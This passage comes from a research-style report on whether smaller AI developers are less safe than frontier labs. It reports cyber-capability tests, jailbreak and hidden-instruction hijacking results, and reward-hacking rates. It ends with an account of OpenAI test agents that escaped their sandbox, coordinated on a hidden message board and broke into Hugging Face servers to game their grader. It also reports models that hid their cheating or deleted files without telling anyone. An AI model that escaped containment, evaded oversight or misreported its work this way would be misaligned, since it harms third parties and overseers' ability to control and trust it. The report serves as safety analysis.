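| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F (0.33) |

The frontier labs are well ahead here, with an average of 2.3 points against 0.9 for the other large companies and 0.6 for the challengers. In the Transparency Index, they scored no better on average than other large companies. The difference between the last two groups is small, and it would be smaller still without Meta, because the large companies' average would fall to about 0.8. Z.ai also scores slightly higher than Alibaba, which has far more money.

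xAI is the clearest evidence that resources aren't enough. It has some of the largest computing clusters in the industry, yet the Future of Life Institute found no sign of a meaningful safety team and no procedure for turning a bad test result into a decision about release. The company's overall grade fell from D to F in half a year.

The grades cannot show how small developers in general behave, because almost none are included. The institute chose companies mainly by their models' position on a public leaderboard in April 2026, and required at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral and Z.ai are among the smallest companies on the list, but both are far larger than Lightricks or a university laboratory.

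As with the Transparency Index, companies that cooperated tended to score higher. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey and took the top five places. Answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. This may help explain why Z.ai finished just ahead of Alibaba, which did not respond.

A company's country also affects its grade. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese law so that they would not mark companies down for following a different system. It attributes the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own choices. If so, Z.ai's lead over Mistral may reflect Chinese rules more than the two companies' own efforts. Regulation does not guarantee a passing grade, though, since DeepSeek is subject to the same laws and failed.

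Mistral objected that the method penalises open models. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that businesses decide how to deploy its open-weight models and can build in the controls they need. The objection is partly fair for indicators such as protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, where an open-weight developer can do little. But it doesn't explain the F for risk assessment, because a developer can test a model as easily before publishing the weights as before offering it as a paid service. Z.ai and Alibaba also publish weights, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

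The grades depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement. Reviewers could choose how to weigh the indicators within an area, and not every reviewer graded every area. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the seven disagreed. Axios pointed out that several of them, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, have long warned about catastrophic risk from AI. One of the six areas is existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could escape human control, and a reviewer who thought that danger remote might have graded Mistral less harshly there. The order of the companies is therefore more reliable than their letter grades, and the gap between the frontier labs and the rest is wide enough that it would remain even if reviewers disagreed considerably about the weights.

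### Written frameworks, from Anthropic to Cohere

Smaller companies are better represented in a study of what safety frameworks promise. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments persuaded a group of AI companies to commit to publishing such frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates the twelve that had appeared against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider".

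| Group | Overall scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% | 29% |
| Other large companies | Meta 21%, Microsoft 18%, Amazon 18%, xAI 16%, NVIDIA 16% | 18% |
| Smaller signatories | G42 24%, Magic 11%, Naver 10%, Cohere 8% | 13% |

This table uses "smaller" loosely. G42 is a well-funded technology group in Abu Dhabi and Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine, though neither builds models on the scale of the frontier labs. Magic, which makes coding models, and Cohere, a Canadian firm that sells language models to businesses, are closer to the usual idea of a small developer. G42's result also calls for caution because SaferAI helped write its framework. Without G42, the smaller signatories average 10%, about a third of the frontier labs' score.

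The gap is widest on what Stelling and colleagues call risk treatment, the measures a company promises to take against a danger, such as protecting the weights from theft or monitoring use. The frontier labs average 35% on this and the smaller signatories 13%. These measures are expensive, and a company that can't afford them may be wise not to promise them. Size matters less on governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. G42 scored 38%, slightly more than OpenAI, and Naver scored 18% to Google DeepMind's 12%. A company needs no extra computing power to name an executive in charge of risk and let them stop a release, but only four companies' frameworks mention anyone like that. Cohere's is one of them, although it gives no details.

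Cohere's low score partly reflects a disagreement about which dangers deserve attention. Its framework explicitly excludes nuclear and radiological risks, and the risk of models that copy themselves or act on their own, because Cohere considers the research on them immature. Stelling and colleagues gave most companies little credit for explaining why they excluded a risk. Cohere's choice is easier to defend than the same choice would be at OpenAI, because Cohere's models help office workers search documents.

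No company scored well. The median was 18%, and a framework that combined the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve would score 54%. Since all twelve documents are public, a small company could easily copy much of that wording, but doing so would help only if the company followed it. Stelling and colleagues scored the text of the frameworks, not the companies' conduct, and they note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

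These ratings are not fully independent of the Safety Index, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence when it graded frameworks for the Index. The ratings also cover a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

### Who has signed what

Large and small companies differ more clearly in whether they kept the Seoul promise than in their scores. Of the 18 signatories that Stelling and colleagues name, all eight frontier labs and other large companies had published a framework. Of the other ten, only Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver had. The six that had not were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu AI (the Chinese name of Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory in Abu Dhabi. Two more large signatories, IBM and Samsung, are not among the 18, so the large companies' record may not be perfect.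 According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework by July 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the promise.

The Seoul commitments were meant for companies at or near the frontier, and none of AI21 Labs, Writer, Midjourney, Black Forest Labs or Lightricks signed them. More small developers signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Pleias and Writer, alongside Mistral and the three frontier labs. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

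A small company's signature on the code is little evidence of how it tests its models, because the demanding chapter on safety and security applies only to models classified by law as posing systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. A company such as Writer mainly takes on duties about documentation and copyright. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories with systemic-risk models must give a framework to the EU's AI Office. This duty is separate from publishing one, so Mistral could have a framework that regulators have read and the public hasn't.

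### Who gets tested by a government

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) do much of the official testing of advanced models. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after their release. Testing before release can reveal a problem while the lab still has time to fix it.

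Developers of open-weight models generally get their results later. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for download on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that CAISI and its British counterpart jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, the month of its release. CAISI compared K3 with GLM-5.2, which it called the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June. The tests did not require either developer's agreement, but Z.ai and Moonshot could not have withdrawn their models if the results had been alarming.

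Both bodies choose which models to test based on capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared leading open and closed models, and the open ones it named were GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A developer with 300 employees can attract a government's attention if its model is capable enough. A developer of modest models will probably never hear from either body, and must run its own tests or pay someone else to. This approach uses scarce government testers sensibly, but it leaves the developers with the fewest resources without free expert help.

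The US government can also halt a release. The Commerce Department used export controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its June launch, and the Future of Life Institute notes that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. To stop an open-weight model, the government would have to act before the developer published the weights, and it would have no authority over a Chinese developer.

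### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, the challenger Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but voluntarily held back its weights for safety reasons. It said it would release them in about two weeks, once it had completed security assessments and strengthened its safeguards, and that selected partners would get access first. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI is not a neutral source, because it had co-written a risk framework for open-weight models with Z.ai.

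Z.ai had reason to worry, because GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4% for its predecessor. The model card for *GLM-5.3* describes the new ability as "emergent", but Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The company must therefore have expected some improvement, though the size of it may have been a surprise.

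Z.ai's safeguards were screening for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to refuse malicious tasks. The company also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Only the refusal training stays with the downloaded weights, and users can train it away. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would not be able to control how people used or modified the model after release.

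OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the launch on 17 August and warned that open models with such skills would probably speed up the growth of cyber threats, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai published the weights anyway on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. A company representative said Z.ai had used the time for a comprehensive safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The same article describes an unusual licence, which lets anyone run or retrain the model and sell services based on it, but requires organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before they offer it to others as a service. The review requirement therefore applies to large cloud companies, which are likely to have strong security teams of their own, but not to small hosts.

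Outside groups published their assessments after the weights were public. CAISI released its findings on 17 September. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic is a competitor that sells restricted access to similar abilities, so their conclusion that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards" needs support from others. The security firm Irregular published tests in late October, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). By then the model was widely available, and its Hugging Face page has recorded more than 410,000 downloads in a single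 month.

The delay still had some value. It gave selected partners two weeks with the model before attackers could get it, and it set an example that other challengers can follow without giving up much. But Z.ai announced an approximate release date before it had finished the assessments, and then met it. It has no public framework with a threshold that would have forced a longer wait, and its model card doesn't include results from the extra evaluation. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any finding could have stopped the release.

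Z.ai also defended releasing the model, saying that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software need such tools as much as the large companies in Project Glasswing do. It offered to audit selected open-source projects. Axios reported that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models after American models refused to help. The strength of Z.ai's argument depends on whether defenders can repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, and two weeks is little time for repairs.

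### The frontier labs loosen their own promises

While Z.ai was taking a first step, the frontier labs were retreating from stronger commitments. In earlier versions of their frameworks, they promised to pause development, alone if necessary, when a model came close to certain dangers. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these promises, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its reviewers said this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, and the institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change it made in the third version of its framework.

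Some of the companies justify the change by arguing that if one lab stops while its rivals continue, the dangerous capability will arrive anyway, and the lab that cared most about safety will have less influence over what happens next. The release of GLM-5.3 lends this argument some support. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, and less than five months later anyone could download GLM-5.3, which has many of the same abilities.

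But every company can make the same argument at once. Stelling and colleagues warn that when developers measure their own risk against that of competitors, standards can fall across the whole industry. A release by the least careful of the capable developers could then loosen the duties of all the others. The frontier labs' customers and regulators therefore have a reason to care about safety at the challengers, even if they never use a challenger's model.

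Anthropic and OpenAI say they support the option of a coordinated pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one too. The Future of Life Institute reports that, under their conditions, well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop simultaneously on identical terms that others could verify. No company has promised to pause first, and the proposals do not specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it was over.

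A lab with a weaker promise may still stop. OpenAI restricted work on Astra a month after the Safety Index appeared, despite some disadvantage to itself and without any agreement from its rivals. But it did so under its own framework and based on its own tests.

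## Do outside tests find that smaller developers' models are less safe?

Outside testers can give a model tasks and record what it does, so they don't have to rely on the developer's own account. In 2026 they found that Z.ai and Moonshot, both near-frontier challengers, had released models that would help develop cyberattacks without objecting. But when a security company measured how often models cheat, the worst results came from Google and xAI, two of the industry's largest companies. The best-documented tests cover roughly ten companies, none of them as small as AI21 Labs or a university group.

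### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

Z.ai is small by revenue. It took in $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), little more than Anthropic took in each day in the first half of 2026. But its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

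CAISI measured cyber ability with two benchmarks. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model must build the most powerful attack it can from each flaw, and its score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. The other, CTF-Archive, is a collection of difficult hacking puzzles. CAISI also ran PortBench, a private test of ordinary programming in which a model rewrites a tool in another language. For these tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without their surrounding filters, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

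| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 21% | 39% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | no score | 32% (estimated) | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 38% | 48% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 41% | 71% | 78% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 57% | 66% | 80% |

CAISI then tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to help an attacker. The model refused most of 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, both with and without a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which call for a working attack with no stated criminal purpose. On sensitive biology questions, it answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested.

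GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking. When a model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task, an attacker can hide instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the agent will read. CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each situation, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI also used a program that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models but fewer than closed American models. The result for tailored attacks is less certain because it comes from a single malicious task.

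CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, as anyone who downloads the model can. For the tests of refusals and hijacking, it used the American models as the public gets them, with their filters on. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker can get from each model, but less so of how carefully each company trained its model, because filters may account for some of the American models' refusals. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service, where Z.ai could run similar filters. Z.ai had published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's cyber ability, its resistance to hijacking or its refusals.

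Refusals are also much easier to remove from an open-weight model than from a closed one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). GLM-5.2's good results on malicious requests therefore apply only to unaltered copies.

SaferAI, the nonprofit that rated the companies' safety frameworks, reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the group's tasks in offensive cyber or dual-use biology (biology that could serve either research or weapons). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. These results come from The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites reporting by TechCrunch and doesn't give the number or wording of the tasks.

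SaferAI's finding seems to conflict with CAISI's, since GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's malicious cyber requests. The most likely explanation is that those 30 requests stated a harmful aim, while CAISI's exploit tasks, and probably SaferAI's tasks, did not. GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on stated bad intent than on how dangerous the work is, and an attacker can leave the intent out. But a security consultant testing a client's network has to make much the same requests, and a model that refuses all of them is of little use for that job.

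### Kimi K3 in a simulated attack

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested it together and released their first results on 23 July, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench and a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The ExploitBench figure for the leading American models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

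| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws for which the model ran code of its choice, of 41 | 0 | not given | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | not given | 6 and 7 for the best two |

GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score is slightly higher here than in CAISI's own report, so differences of two or three points between models may not mean much. The gap between K3 and the leading American models is far larger. K3 never reached the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, in which the attacker takes over the target.

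K3 completed the whole simulated network attack once. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so a well-run company would be harder to attack.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The weights were not yet public when the first results appeared, so the testers probably used a hosted version. If Moonshot was the host, its filters did not block the attacks either. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that Moonshot runs a filter on its own service, and compares K3 on that service with the same model on another company's computers without the filter. This is a sensible way to separate the effects of a model's training from those of the safeguards added around it.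 But the second version also had its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the filter alone might not explain a difference between the two.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

A challenger's lax safeguards matter more when its model is close to the frontier. AISI measured how far each open-weight model trailed by finding the earlier closed model it matched on cyber tasks and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

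AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2's cyber ability with that of Opus 4.6 gives a similar lag of four months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier estimated a lag of four to eight months for AI abilities in general.

The measured lag depends on the test. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that could not have leaked into its training data. A developer's choice of benchmarks can make its model look closer to the frontier than it is. AISI's method may make open-weight models look further behind than they are, because its testers made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

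Lower prices also narrow the gap for an attacker. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model. Extra attempts help if a model succeeds occasionally, as K3 did, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

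AISI cautioned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. At least one appears to have done so. Z.ai reported that its next model, GLM-5.3, whose weights it held back for two weeks, scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai ran its own test, but its figure for GLM-5.2 was only three points above CAISI's, so the two sets of scores are roughly comparable. A law that exempts developers from testing because they are small would have to account for how quickly they can catch up.

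### Open weights or company size?

The evaluations of GLM-5.2 and K3 compare open-weight models with closed ones, so OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b is a better guide to the effect of developer size. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested it as an agent. Direct attacks, which give the agent a harmful instruction, succeeded 70.0% of the time, and indirect attacks, which plant the instruction in material the agent works with, 32.8%. The model was substantially less safe than every closed model in the comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

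OpenAI had the money and staff to train gpt-oss-120b as thoroughly as its closed models, so the developer's size cannot explain this result. The model recognised openly malicious programming requests fairly well, and such attacks succeeded only 25.0% of the time. It did much worse when a request to steal passwords or weaken access controls looked like routine work. GLM-5.2, which comes from a much smaller company in a different country, showed the same weakness in CAISI's tests.

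A larger comparison, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), tested 72 language models on controlling a robot that looks after patients. The median rate of safety violations was 23.7% for the 26 closed models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. But OpenAI's closed gpt-3.5-turbo, which is several years old, had a rate of 93.3%, about as bad as the worst open-weight models. Age seems to matter too, and a small developer that builds on an old model may inherit its weaknesses.

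*DeepSight* (2026) found that open and closed models had very similar safety scores on text-only tests, but the gap grew when the tests also used images. One reason the tests disagree may be that many text benchmarks use openly harmful questions, which most developers now train their models to refuse. Fewer developers may have trained their models to recognise harm in a long task or a picture. If so, a developer can release a model that scores well on the easiest safety tests to run but behaves unsafely as an agent.

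Large companies also differ from one another. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models from five of them on the same safety benchmarks and against jailbreaks. The percentages are the share of each model's answers that were safe.

| Model | Company | Standard benchmarks | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 92% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 88% | 41% |
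| Doubao 1.8 | ByteDance | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL | Alibaba | 80% | 33% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 67% | 46% |

All five companies have enormous resources, yet 25 points separate the first from the last on the standard benchmarks. The order also changes under attack, with Grok rising from fifth to second. Ma and colleagues used Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen family, to judge most of the answers, so the scores depend partly on its judgments. The tested models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

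### How often models cheat

Unlike refusal tests, which use harmful requests, tests for reward hacking give an agent an ordinary task and record whether it cheats, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. Gray Swan, a security startup that tests AI models, published results for 20 models in December 2026 as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each model worked through 25 scenarios several times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The table shows the share of runs in which agents cheated.

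| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and possibly others | Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
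| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A company's size doesn't predict how its models behave. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, and Anthropic's cheating rate fell by more than two-thirds between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. All four open-weight models cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, and the best of them cheated less than Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A customer would learn more from a particular model's results than from its developer's name or size.

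Size may still help at the top of the ranking, where OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. Heavy spending may be needed to reduce cheating to a few per cent, but Gray Swan's results can't show whether a small developer could do the same. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the open-weight models near the bottom came from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train their models on, is richer than any of the frontier labs, so its poor result doesn't show how a shortage of money affects cheating.

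The exact ranking is uncertain. Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, which overlaps with the scores of several models ranked near it. The gap between the two Google models is wide enough that it is not in doubt. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test questions secret, so outsiders can't check whether the scenarios are fair.

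A low score on one test doesn't mean that a lab's models behave well everywhere. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Newer models don't always behave better either. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026), OpenAI's new model attacked targets outside its assigned task more often than two of its predecessors did. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, and every target was simulated. The model in that test was an earlier version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first in Gray Swan's ranking.

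### Less training, a different choice or a weaker model

A smaller developer's model may do worse in a safety test because the developer did less safety training or decided that the model should refuse less. The model's bad answers may also matter less because it isn't capable enough to do much harm. These possibilities call for different responses, and a single score rarely distinguishes between them.

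Tests of hijacking are the best evidence about training, because no developer wants its agent to obey instructions hidden in a stranger's email. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports that when Gray Swan tried 15 such attacks on each model, at least one succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Nvidia and Moonshot probably trained their models less against hijacking, or less effectively, though filters around the closed models could account for part of the gap.

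A developer with a small budget can still make a model that resists hijacking. None of the public attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, whose developer, Z.ai, earns far less than Nvidia. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hijacking but did much worse than OpenAI's on cheating. Developers seem to work harder to prevent some failures than others, and a company's priorities may matter as much as how much it spends.

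Refusals are harder to interpret, because a developer may want its model to help with work that another developer blocks. Z.ai has argued that small security teams need strong cyber tools. That view could explain why a model rejects openly criminal requests but builds an attack when nobody mentions a crime, but so could training that covered only the obvious cases. A published policy on which requests GLM-5.2 should refuse would help show which explanation is right, but Z.ai published no safety framework for the model.

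Where a developer is based may also affect its safety priorities. China's AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse involving biology or hacking, according to Graham Webster of Stanford University, as reported by The Next Web. A Chinese company with a limited safety budget has good reason to spend it first on what its government checks. Its model might then refuse many political questions but few biological ones, and a test that covered only biology would make the company look more careless than it is.

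A bad refusal score can be less alarming when the model has weak abilities. Kimi K3 attempted every attack that AISI and CAISI gave it, but it could not take over the target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. CAISI's biology test records whether a model answers and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct. A model that confidently gives useless instructions could therefore score as badly as one that gives accurate instructions, though it would be far less help to someone trying to make a weapon.

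This defence doesn't work well for GLM-5.2, because it matches a frontier model from February 2026 on cyber tasks. The defence also fails for harms that take little skill. Even a fairly weak image generator can make a convincing fake nude of a real person, and a fairly weak chatbot can encourage someone to hurt themselves. For these harms, a small developer's refusals and filters matter as much as a frontier lab's.

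### Models from truly small developers

The tests with the most detailed results provide little evidence about smaller developers. AISI and CAISI tested models from Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, not AI21 Labs or Writer. Ma and colleagues compared two image generators under attack, and Google's Nano Banana Pro produced safe results 54% of the time, compared with 20% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Because the scores of two giant companies differ this much, neither is a sound basis for guessing how Midjourney or Black Forest Labs would do.

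The health-robot benchmark covers the widest range of models. It also tested whether retraining a model on medical material makes it safer, which matters to hospitals and university groups because they often adapt an existing model rather than build their own. But its two medians group models by whether their weights are open. An open-weight model from Alibaba counts in the same group as one from a laboratory with ten staff, so the 72.8% figure is not a score for small developers.

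It is therefore unclear whether AI21 Labs' Jamba resists hijacking as well as GLM-5.2 does, or whether a university's retrained model still refuses what the original refused. It is also unclear whether small developers' models would do worse than large companies' models of similar age and ability. Small developers have fewer people to do safety training, but some start from a large company's model and may keep much of that model's safety training.

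A fairer test would compare AI21 Labs' Jamba with an IBM Granite model of similar age and ability. Both companies publish weights and sell mainly to other businesses, so neither openness nor type of customer could explain a difference in the results. The testers would run both models on their own computers without filters, and give them openly harmful requests, harmful tasks that look routine, and documents with hidden instructions. One pair would not be enough, since IBM is unusually thorough for a large company and AI21 Labs is unusually open for a small one. Testing several such pairs would show much more about the effect of size than another comparison between a Chinese open-weight model and Claude.

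## What does the record of incidents show?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of real companies and a government agency during testing or training. The fullest record on a small developer concerns Character.AI, a chatbot company that families sued after their teenage children harmed themselves or died. OpenAI and Anthropic found most of their incidents by searching their own logs, while Character.AI's came to light mainly through the courts.

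### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced the usual safeguards to measure their full ability, but the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they got out through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages to the test computers and was connected to the internet. The agents discovered that they could leave messages there for one another and make the service send requests to outside websites for them.

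The agents were mostly trying to cheat. Their test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Some agents looked for answers on Hugging Face. They found 14 exposed login credentials for the site and used previously unknown flaws to run commands on dozens of its servers. Most of the agents already had the right answers by then. They had read that the grading program might reject an answer obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version didn't check for this, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

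Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which one of them, Greenblatt (2026), summarised in a post with the same title. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. The most common motive they gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it.

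| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents in Artifactory |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet through Artifactory |
| 4 July | The agents' heavy activity crashes Artifactory |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding Artifactory, and agents get back onto the internet the same day |
| 10–12 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its servers |
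| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

Hugging Face, a far smaller company than OpenAI, noticed the attack, contained it and told the public three days before OpenAI's alert. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a language model sorting through the company's security data flagged the intrusion. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to the police. It also used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

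OpenAI had more chances to notice. An internal team saw forbidden internet access and some of the messages in late May, but the people who handled the Artifactory crash in July did not know about the message board. They removed exposed credentials, unknowingly wiped the board, and let the tests resume. The warning apparently did not reach those who could have acted on it. A staff shortage is an unlikely explanation, since OpenAI had plenty of security staff.

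OpenAI then restricted access to the weights of the research model that had led the attack, delayed some training runs, tightened its test environments and used more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning. It was slow to publish some of this. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions about the attack.

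### A Medicare portal and a late email

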